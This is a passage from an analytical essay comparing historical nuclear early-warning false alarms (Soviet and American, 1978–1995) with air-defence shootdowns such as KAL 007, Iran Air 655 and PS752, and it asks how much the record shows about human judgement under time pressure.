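From January 1979 to June 1980 the officers held 3,703 missile display conferences for routine reasons, such as a satellite detecting a harmless source of heat. They held another 147, about two a week, to assess detected objects that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

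There is no comparable Soviet count, so any comparison with 1983 has to rely on individual alarms that later became known.

### Test data mistaken for an attack

The 1978 false alarm, which the early-warning army cancelled about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, began as a demonstration. On 13 January a senior Communist Party official was visiting a radar site in the Soviet Far East. According to Podvig, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show how the system worked, without telling the division or the army. The training data contained a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Podvig does not explain how the army's officers found out it was false.

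A similar mistake followed in March 1979, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*. A crew was testing a reserve computer with the path of an imaginary missile from an American base to a Soviet city. They switched the computer to combat mode before anyone had confirmed that the test path was disconnected. The resulting false alarm did not set off the launch procedure either.

The most frightening case occurred in the United States on the morning of 9 November 1979, when a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning display and showed a massive Soviet attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) explains that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. Petrov's best reason for doubting the 1983 alarm, the small number of missiles, would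 not have applied.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the flying command post from which the president would have run a nuclear war, without him on board. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), written inside the White House, relays a report by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, on how officers then caught the error. Within 60 seconds, staff at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the data did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were tracking none. In less than six minutes the conference had judged the warning false.

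Brown told President Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Forden, however, writes that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commanders, but he also had good reason to sound reassuring.

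The investigators were less sure of the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that after four months of tests they could not reproduce the failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

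### Real objects mistaken for an attack

In other cases a sensor detected something real, and either the computer or the crew misjudged what it was or where it was going.

The closest American parallel to Petrov's alarm came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to the call that followed and described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, as the rules technically required. While he hesitated, no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact passed, so he decided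 against it. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

Like Petrov, this officer had only minutes to judge an attack that a single sensor reported at full confidence. He also had a second radar to compare it with, which Petrov did not have in the first minutes, and because the missile's flight was short, he soon knew whether the attack was real.

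The March 1980 warning also involved real missiles, several of which Soviet submarines had launched in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The computer estimated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers learned that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

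In one case the computer corrected itself. In July 1978 a Soviet radar tracked a Chinese test missile, and the program issued an attack warning because its designers had stored a simplified outline of the Soviet border to save memory. After 25 seconds the program calculated that the missile would land in a Chinese desert and withdrew the warning. The only source for this incident is the list on GlobalSecurity.org, which gives no reference.

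The Norwegian rocket launch of 25 January 1995 is the best known of these cases and the least clear. Scientists launched the rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It was larger than any launched there before and climbed to about 1,500 km. Forden writes that its flight resembled that of an American Trident missile fired to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion at high altitude. Norway had announced the launch, but the announcement apparently never reached the radar crew.

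The day after the 1995 launch, President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to consult his commanders. Podvig points out that no disinterested source has confirmed this, and that officers may only have demonstrated the briefcase to him that day. Forden argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack, since Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has established who recognised the error or how long it took.

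### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented false warning of missile attack. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* brings together the official accounts, including a NORAD chronology called *3/6 June False Indications*.

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other three command posts to test the lines. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent computer chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other posts saw.

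The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display at the Maryland post showed 9,000. Both counts disappeared before anyone acted. The alarm on 3 June began at about 2.25 a.m. Washington time.

| Minutes after first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines, and 200 after 18 seconds |
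| 2 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 4 | The display clears, and the crews switch off their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
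| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command stands down a minute later |

Soon after the missile display conference began, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

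The duty officers took two to three minutes to recognise the error, according to Brown (1980) in *False Missile Alerts*. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that Brown told Carter the officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. Hart and Goldwater, drawing on interviews with Air Force staff, write that the officers disbelieved the alarm because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

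Closing the incident took ten times as long. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because NORAD had already called the information false nine minutes earlier. The upgrade to a threat assessment conference also automatically triggered protective measures. The president's flying command post had already taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, and according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed to the Pentagon, the senior watch officer held it on the ground. The Pacific command post took off after officers had recognised the alarm as false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

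Brzezinski may have come close to waking the president that night. According to Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, Brzezinski said that Odom called him at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called again to say it was a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better, because the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m. and the June displays showed similar counts of 200 and then 2,020 missiles. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was preparing to alert Carter to an attack that the warning officers no longer believed in.

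NORAD put its computers back into their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June it returned. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the Maryland post's showed 2,020. Engineers had installed a software trap to catch the error, but it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time the officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes.

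### Did the checklist beat the judgement?

Podvig takes the false alarms of June 1980 as evidence that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He thinks neither alarm justified even a missile display conference. The officers kept following their procedures because their checklists had no entry for a machine they didn't trust and couldn't explain, and they did not feel free to add one. He thinks the problem would be worse if the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI program, because calling NORAD would not help if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its assessment.

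Hart and Goldwater drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had evaluated the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, since the planes have only a few minutes to escape an attack.

The two readings partly concern different decisions. A rule that orders crews to start their engines on any warning can be sensible even if the warning is nearly always false, because the crews can switch the engines off again. Brown defended the rule on these grounds. On 3 June the officers followed the checklist for the easily reversed steps and used their own judgement about whether the attack was real. Podvig's criticism is strongest for 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing false messages, and for the decision to upgrade the conference on 3 June.

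The incident does not show whether following a checklist would have led the officers to take an irreversible step, because the alarm never came close to one. Sending the bombers to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

The Air Force then changed its checklist. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The officers had already made this comparison in their heads before the checklist required it.

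### How the alarms compare

| Alarm | What went wrong | Who caught it | How fast | By what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978, Soviet | Training data | Early-warning army | About 7 minutes before the supposed impact | Unknown |
| March 1979, Soviet | Calibration data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| October 1979, American | Falling rocket body | Pentagon duty officer | Within minutes | No second radar track, no impact |
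| November 1979, American | Test scenario | Officers at several posts | Doubts in 1 minute, verdict in under 6 | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| March 1980, American | Soviet training launch | NORAD and the Pentagon | 5 minutes | Missiles landed in Kamchatka |
| June 1980, American | Faulty chip | Officers at all posts | 2 to 3 minutes, but 32 to close | Sensors showed nothing, displays disagreed |
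| September 1983, Soviet | Sunlight | Petrov | Perhaps under 5 minutes | Too few missiles, nothing visible in the picture |
| January 1995, Russian | Research rocket | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Petrov's alarm was typical in its outcome and roughly typical in its speed, but unusual in the evidence available to him. In other false alarms, officers usually had a working sensor that contradicted a faulty computer or another sensor. Forden notes that in three of the four best-known alarms, those of 1979, 1980 and 1995, satellites that detected no attack showed that the alarm was false. In 1983 a satellite was the source of the error. Petrov had no second type of sensor to consult at first, so he had to rely much more on his expectations about how an attack would look.

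Petrov was also unusually alone. In the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, officers at several command posts assessed the same warning and could confer by telephone. In June, the disagreement between their screens was one of the clues that the warning was false. The American cases are therefore better evidence for redundant sensors and several separate teams than for giving one person a veto.

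### One command post in thirty

All these cases share a weakness as evidence about people: nobody knows how many officers would have decided differently. The mid-1970s incident in the Soviet missile forces is a partial exception. The mistaken alert order went to about thirty command posts, from the central post down to the divisions, and only one post, at a division, obeyed it.

This looks like a failure rate of about 3%, and it is the nearest thing to an experiment in the record. But the posts may not have judged separately. If some of them telephoned each other, or a superior told them to ignore the order, the twenty-nine or so correct decisions could amount to only a few independent decisions. It is also unclear whether the officers suspected the machine or simply noticed that the order had come in the wrong form. The order only raised readiness, so obeying it was not a gross mistake.

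Even a 3% chance of obeying a false order can be too high if a single obedient post can do the damage. If each of thirty posts has a one in thirty chance of obeying, at least one will obey about 64% of the time, since 1 − (29/30)³⁰ is about 0.64. In 1983, by contrast, several posts in a row would have had to endorse the alarm before it could do any damage.

### What ten successes prove

Suppose that officers who receive a false alarm of attack wrongly endorse it with probability *f*. The chance that *n* of them in a row get it right is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, if their decisions are independent. Statisticians often ask which values of *f* would make such an unbroken run so unlikely, less than 5%, that they can be ruled out "at 95% confidence". The highest value that survives this test is

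*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Correct decisions in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Petrov is a single case. Even if 95 out of 100 officers in his position would have confirmed the alarm, there would still have been a 5% chance that the officer on duty was one who would not. His success is therefore very weak evidence of how often officers would reject such an alarm.

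Adding the other alarms helps only a little. The eight in the comparison table, together with those of 28 May and 6 June 1980, make ten that ended without an irreversible step, which is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. The three alarms of May and June 1980 came from the same chip and involved largely the same organisations. If they count as one, there are eight successes and the limit rises to 31%. The mid-1970s incident, with one failure in thirty, gives a tighter limit of about 15%, but this assumes that the posts were independent, which is doubtful.

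These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The officers had good reasons for their decisions, which suggests that it is. Even so, the limits show that the record gives little support to statements such as Brown's assurance to Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause.

The 147 American conferences on possible threats are a much larger sample. If officers judged all of them correctly, the highest failure rate consistent with the record falls to about 2%. At the 1979 pace of 78 conferences a year, that rate would still mean more than one failure a year. Most of these cases were also easy, so success in them is little evidence of how officers would handle an alarm like the one in November 1979.

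### Which alarms we hear about

The record of false alarms includes no full-scale nuclear war partly because of an *observation selection effect*, a bias that occurs when some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. If a false alarm had led to such a war, there might be no historians to count it.

If each of ten serious alarms had a 1% chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be about 90%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 11%. Ordinarily, ten alarms without a war would therefore favour the lower risk by more than eight to one. But if a war would have left no observers, any observer would find that no war had occurred, whichever risk was correct, and philosophers disagree about how much can be inferred from such a record.

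The effect is weaker than this suggests. A nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left survivors, some of whom would have known how it began. More importantly, the steps towards a launch do not destroy the evidence. If officers had often let false alarms through, there should be records of presidents joining missile attack conferences, and by October 1980 there had been none. On the Soviet and Russian side, Podvig notes that no account of the 1995 incident suggests that Yeltsin gave the preliminary command. The lack of these intermediate steps is better evidence of safety than the lack of a war, although Soviet secrecy makes it much less reliable for the Soviet side.

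Fame distorts the sample in another way. Before June 1980 the Americans kept no record of false warnings caused by computer faults, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year. Odom's October 1979 alarm was hardly known until the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) drew attention to it. Alarms become famous if they are frightening, somebody is willing to talk, and the story has a hero. Petrov's has all three. The officers who cancelled the alarm of 1978 and the duty officer who held back in October 1979 acted similarly but are almost unknown. An officer who believed a false alarm until a superior corrected him also gets little publicity, because neither he nor his service would want to advertise it.

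The timing of the known alarms may have been lucky too. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The Soviet launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had happened on the same night, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the screens showed thousands of false ones.

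### The missing half of the test

Every known warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. An officer who always said "false" without looking at the screen would have been right about all ten of the alarms counted here and all 147 of the American conferences. An officer with excellent judgment would have the same record, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and further false alarms would not help distinguish them. The record includes no real attacks, so it cannot rule out any rate of failing to recognize one.

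The warning systems have come closer to being tested. Forden reports that American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. This is good evidence that the sensors can detect real launches, but Scuds were short-range weapons, the war had already begun, and nobody had a reason to disbelieve the warnings.

The accident of November 1979, when the screens showed what a real attack would have looked like, came closest to testing how people would respond to one. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, and they began the procedures for a mass attack. They dismissed the warning only after the satellites and radars did not confirm it, and in a real attack those sensors would have confirmed it. This suggests that American officers at the time did not habitually dismiss every warning as false. It is only one case,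 though, and NORAD's briefers later told Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start.

By the following June, Brown was worried about the opposite error, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, and noticed what seemed to be some confusion even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, had already complained in a November 1979 memo (State Department, 1979) that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

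Podvig lists the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems among the things that reduced the danger of nuclear war. The same distrust would have made it easier to dismiss the first reports of a real attack, but it is unknown how many officers would have done so.

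## What happened when air defence crews had minutes or seconds?

Unlike nuclear warning officers, air defence crews have had to recognise real attacks, so their history includes missed attacks as well as false alarms. They also control the weapon themselves. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of their decisions to fire, in some cases to the second, but nobody has reconstructed Petrov's decision in that much detail.

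### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a fighter from the Soviet Air Defence Forces, which also included Petrov's unit, shot down the South Korean airliner Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Boeing 747 was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage. Its crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode, and it drifted increasingly far north of its route until it crossed the Kamchatka peninsula. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby to monitor a Soviet missile test, and Soviet controllers assumed that it was the intruder. Fighters took off but failed to reach the airliner, which flew on over the Sea of Okhotsk towards Sakhalin.

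The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, investigated the shooting and later received the Soviet command tapes from Russia. The commanding general in the Sakhalin area learned of the intruder at 17:27 GMT, and the first missile exploded behind the airliner at 18:26. The commanders had 59 minutes, about twice the flight time of a missile from Montana.

At least two people suggested in that time that the aircraft might be an airliner. General Valery Kamensky, who commanded air defence in the Soviet Far East, told his subordinate General Anatoly Kornukov, "We must find out, maybe it is some civilian craft or God knows who." Kornukov answered that no civilian would have flown over Kamchatka, and that he would order an attack if the aircraft crossed the border. At 18:17, when it was back in Soviet airspace, another officer raised the same doubt. The discussion turned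 to whether the aircraft was showing lights, and the order to destroy it went out again with the comment that without lights it could not be a passenger plane.

The fighter pilot, Major Gennady Osipovich, had seen flashing lights. In 1996 he told The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, that he had also seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of plane. He said that "for me this meant nothing", because such a plane is easy to convert for military use. In an earlier interview he said he had not told ground controllers it was a Boeing because nobody asked.

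The radars correctly showed an unidentified aircraft crossing the border that night. People, not machines, misjudged what it was. They could have sought independent evidence, but nobody called the airliner on the emergency radio frequency. Osipovich flashed his lights and fired his cannon, but he later doubted that anyone could have seen the shells, which were not incendiary. When the airliner climbed to save fuel, it slowed down, and the Soviet side took this for an evasive manoeuvre.

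If nobody had fired, the airliner would have left Soviet airspace within minutes. A real spy plane would have escaped with some secrets but harmed nobody. The investigators concluded that time became paramount in the command centres because the aircraft was about to leave; the officers were hurrying to catch it, not to protect anyone. Under the formula that compares the two kinds of error, a commander should fire only if he is nearly certain when waiting would do so little harm.

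The officers knew that letting an intruder escape could ruin their careers. American naval aircraft had flown over Soviet bases in the Kuril Islands that spring, and the Soviet military had dismissed or reprimanded officers who failed to shoot them down.

Osipovich, like Petrov, had several levels of command above him, up to General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the military district and, according to the tapes, authorised the shot. These levels gave little protection because they all started from the same assumption about the RC-135, and Osipovich, the only one who could see the aircraft, did not correct it.

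### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense published Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, with his superiors' comments, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team had recordings from Aegis, the combat system linking the ship's radars, computers and missiles, so it could compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew believed.

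Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The plane's normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship.

| Time after detection | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| About 3 minutes | 40 | The crew is sending radio warnings, and an operator reports an F-14 fighter |
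| About 4 minutes | 28 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| About 5 minutes | 20 | The captain, Will Rogers, decides not to fire yet |
| Over 6 minutes | 15 to 12 | A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 minutes 5 seconds | About 9 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 7 minutes 43 seconds | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner, which is still climbing |

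The F-14 report came from the ship's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio query and reads the code that its transponder returns. The airliner returned its civil code throughout the flight. But an operator also received a single reply in a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. That reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had set the equipment to query the area around the airfield, and it did not follow a moving target unless he adjusted it by hand.

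The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, but his own console would have shown it climbing steadily. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, accepted an explanation based on fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that do not fit. The petty officer kept repeating his warning, and by the end he was yelling it. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed it on without checking the console in front of him, and testified that he had no reason to doubt men he had worked with. The large screens he and Rogers shared could not show altitude in real time.

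The crew's mistake was not automation bias, because Aegis had the correct altitude and civilian transponder code, and an officer who had deferred to its data would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, arguing that even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe had a reason to play the errors down, because he had repeated them in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. It was in fact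 climbing, more slowly and inside the corridor.

Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles is some evidence against Crowe. Rogers already had the F-14 report, the unanswered warnings and his headquarters' agreement that he could fire, but he waited because the aircraft was not emitting any signals that suggested an attack. Over the next two minutes it came closer and he heard that it was diving. The shorter distance alone may have led him to fire, since Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from up to 13 miles. If Crowe was right, the case is stronger evidence against relying on human judgement than a crew error would be, because a captain with accurate information would have killed the same 290 people.

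Estimates of how long Rogers had to decide depend on when the count starts. The ship had just over seven minutes from detection. Crist estimates that Rogers himself knew of the threat for four minutes and had less than one minute to make a real choice. Rogers held fire at 20 miles, which gave his crew about two more minutes, but nobody used them to check the aircraft's altitude or transponder code.

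Another ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles to the east. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the Sides crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. Rogers had tactical command of Sides at the time.

If nobody had fired, the airliner would have flown on to Dubai. Rogers could not know that, and waiting had gone badly for other ships. Iraq had hit the American frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and the Navy then told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. In April 1988 USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian F-4 fighter that, as the airliner later did, ignored repeated warnings and kept closing on the ship.

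### The Patriot batteries

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery, a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer wrongly identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards the crew. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

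The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional study website, gives three minutes from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction. That figure may include the time before the crew reacted and the flight of their missile.

The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had also been trained on generic threats, not on the particular threat from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Unlike Petrov, they had no clear idea of what a real attack would look like.

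The crew made one check, an IFF query, and got no reply, as they would expect from a missile. But the computer already counted a missing reply among its reasons for classifying a track as hostile, so the crew learned little by repeating that test. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

Better evidence was available elsewhere, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

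The inquiry found that if the crew had simply waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the symbol had been correct, a crew that waited might have died.

So it is fair to say that the crew deferred, but their instructors had taught them to. The Register (2004) reported a harsher British verdict, which blamed a "system error" and inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology, but the Ministry said in its summary that the crew were fully trained.

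A Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18 during the invasion, instantly killing its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The loss of two friendly aircraft to Patriots in one short campaign suggests that the system and the way the Army used it were more to blame than the nerves of a single crew.

### Ukraine International 752

The shortest window was in Tehran on 8 January 2020, when Iran's air defences were on high alert hours after it had fired missiles into Iraq. According to the *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, an air defence unit had moved and its crew had failed to realign the system with north, so it displayed every target 107 degrees away from its true direction. An airliner that had just taken off from Tehran appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report it 25 seconds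 after detecting it, through a link that was not working, and fired 45 seconds after detection. He fired a second missile half a minute later, and all 176 people on board died. The rules forbade him to fire without an order, and if he had followed them, the aircraft would have flown on. The air defence coordination centre he was trying to reach had cleared the flight for departure about twenty minutes earlier, and the aircraft's transponder was working normally. This is Iran's account of its own armed forces, and a Canadian government investigation team found it incomplete. In *Key Finding 3*, the team agrees that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a threat, but argues that his commanders should have noticed a misalignment that large.

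### USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 jets from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was accompanying in the Red Sea. The carrier group was under constant threat from missiles and drones fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen, and Business Insider reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg shot down one and nearly hit the other, but nobody died. The pilot of the downed jet was descending towards Truman when he saw the missile rise towards him, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

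The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which the naval news site SeaWaves reprinted, cites a lack of integrated training. Officials said the incident was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

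This shooting does not closely match the Patriot or Vincennes case. The crew misidentified the aircraft, but some of the equipment that should have helped them had failed. They believed that holding fire would let a cruise missile hit a ship, but the jets were returning to the carrier.

The Navy also had a procedure for stopping such a mistake. "Bittersweet" is its code word for possible friendly fire, and calling it in time works like a veto. Commanders had the evidence the cruiser's crew needed, since the jets were flying from their own carrier, but they recognised the danger too late to make the call.

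### Wrong data and misread data

| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | If nobody had fired | Evidence within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | An unidentified intruder, correctly | An American spy plane | Almost an hour | It would have left Soviet airspace | The pilot's view, the emergency radio frequency |
| Iran Air 655 | A climbing aircraft with a civil code, correctly, and one stray military code | A diving F-14 | 4 minutes, under 1 at the end | It would have flown on to Dubai | The altitude on the consoles, USS Sides |
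| British Tornado | An anti-radiation missile, wrongly | The same | About 1 minute | It would have landed in Kuwait | Battalion headquarters, a changing flight path |
| Ukraine International 752 | A target in the wrong direction | A threat to Tehran | 45 seconds | It would have flown on | The centre that had cleared the flight |
| American F/A-18, 2024 | Unclear, with some equipment out of order | A cruise missile | Minutes | It would have landed on its carrier | Commanders in the same group |

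The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of people deferring to a machine that was wrong. In Tehran the system also gave false information, but only because a person had set it up badly, and the operator himself decided that the target was hostile. The false information need not have misled him so completely. The Canadian report *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* states that an operator who uses this type of launcher properly should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner.

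For Korean Air Lines 007 and Iran Air 655, the data were right, but people misread or overlooked them. A rule that crews should question their computers more would not have saved either aircraft, and it might have made matters worse on Vincennes. A rule to trust them more would have helped on Vincennes but could not have helped the Tornado. The crews in both cases lacked a second source of information that did not depend on what they already believed.

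### Crews that held fire

The same records include several correct decisions to hold fire, mostly in passing. The day before the Iran Air shooting, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening, without anyone firing. The comments on Fogarty's report cover that incident in one sentence. Rogers was right to wait at 20 miles, though he later fired. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but never fired at it, which Business Insider's account mentions only because the crew had already shot down one jet.

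The crew in Tehran may also have held fire on other airliners that morning. Nine other flights left the same airport before Flight 752, four of them after the time when Iran says it moved the unit. If the unit was operating by then, its crew saw four airliners in the wrong place and did not fire. Iran says the system was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, in which case the crew made no decision about the earlier flights. The Canadian team doubts this, because a unit on high alert would normally start operating as soon as it had moved.

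Documented cases of crews correctly holding fire are scarce because such a decision usually leaves nothing to investigate. The airliner lands, and at most a log records an unidentified contact. Suppose that crews meet 1,000 harmless aircraft that look threatening and wrongly fire at five of them. If all five shootings lead to inquiries and one in 200 of the correct decisions also reaches the public record, a historian would find about ten cases. Crews would have fired wrongly in about half of those, although the true rate was one in 200.

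The record of nuclear false alarms has the opposite bias, because every known alarm ended without a launch. Petrov's case comes from a list of successes and Rogers's from a list made up mostly of failures, so comparing them cannot show that warning officers have better judgement than ships' crews. The shootings are still good evidence of how such decisions go wrong, because the causes that investigators found do not depend on how often shootings occur.

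Correct decisions to fire are also easy to overlook. Fogarty's findings give one sentence to Wainwright's shot at the Iranian F-4. Ships protecting Truman's group faced real Houthi missiles, and a crew that doubted every alert as Petrov doubted his would eventually have let one through.

### How these decisions differ from Petrov's

These cases differ from 1983 in more than the time available. Petrov probably took less than five minutes, and Rogers knew of the aircraft approaching his ship for about four. The commanders who destroyed Flight 007 had far longer. The Patriot crew and the Tehran operator had much less time than Petrov, and another minute or two might have let them correct their mistakes. But a ship or battery under attack may not survive the delay, whereas the Soviet leadership in 1983 could wait.

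Rogers and the Patriot crew also believed that they themselves would be hit if they held fire, and that firing would prevent it. A launch on Petrov's alarm would have protected nobody, and a mistaken one would have done vastly more harm than the loss of an airliner. In the Flight 007 case, though, nobody on Sakhalin was in danger, and the officers could have let the aircraft go at almost no risk. Of these cases, its balance of risks was the closest to Petrov's, but the officers had the airliner shot down.

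As far as the findings show, the weapon in each of these shootings needed a person to fire it, and the crew consented when they could have refused.

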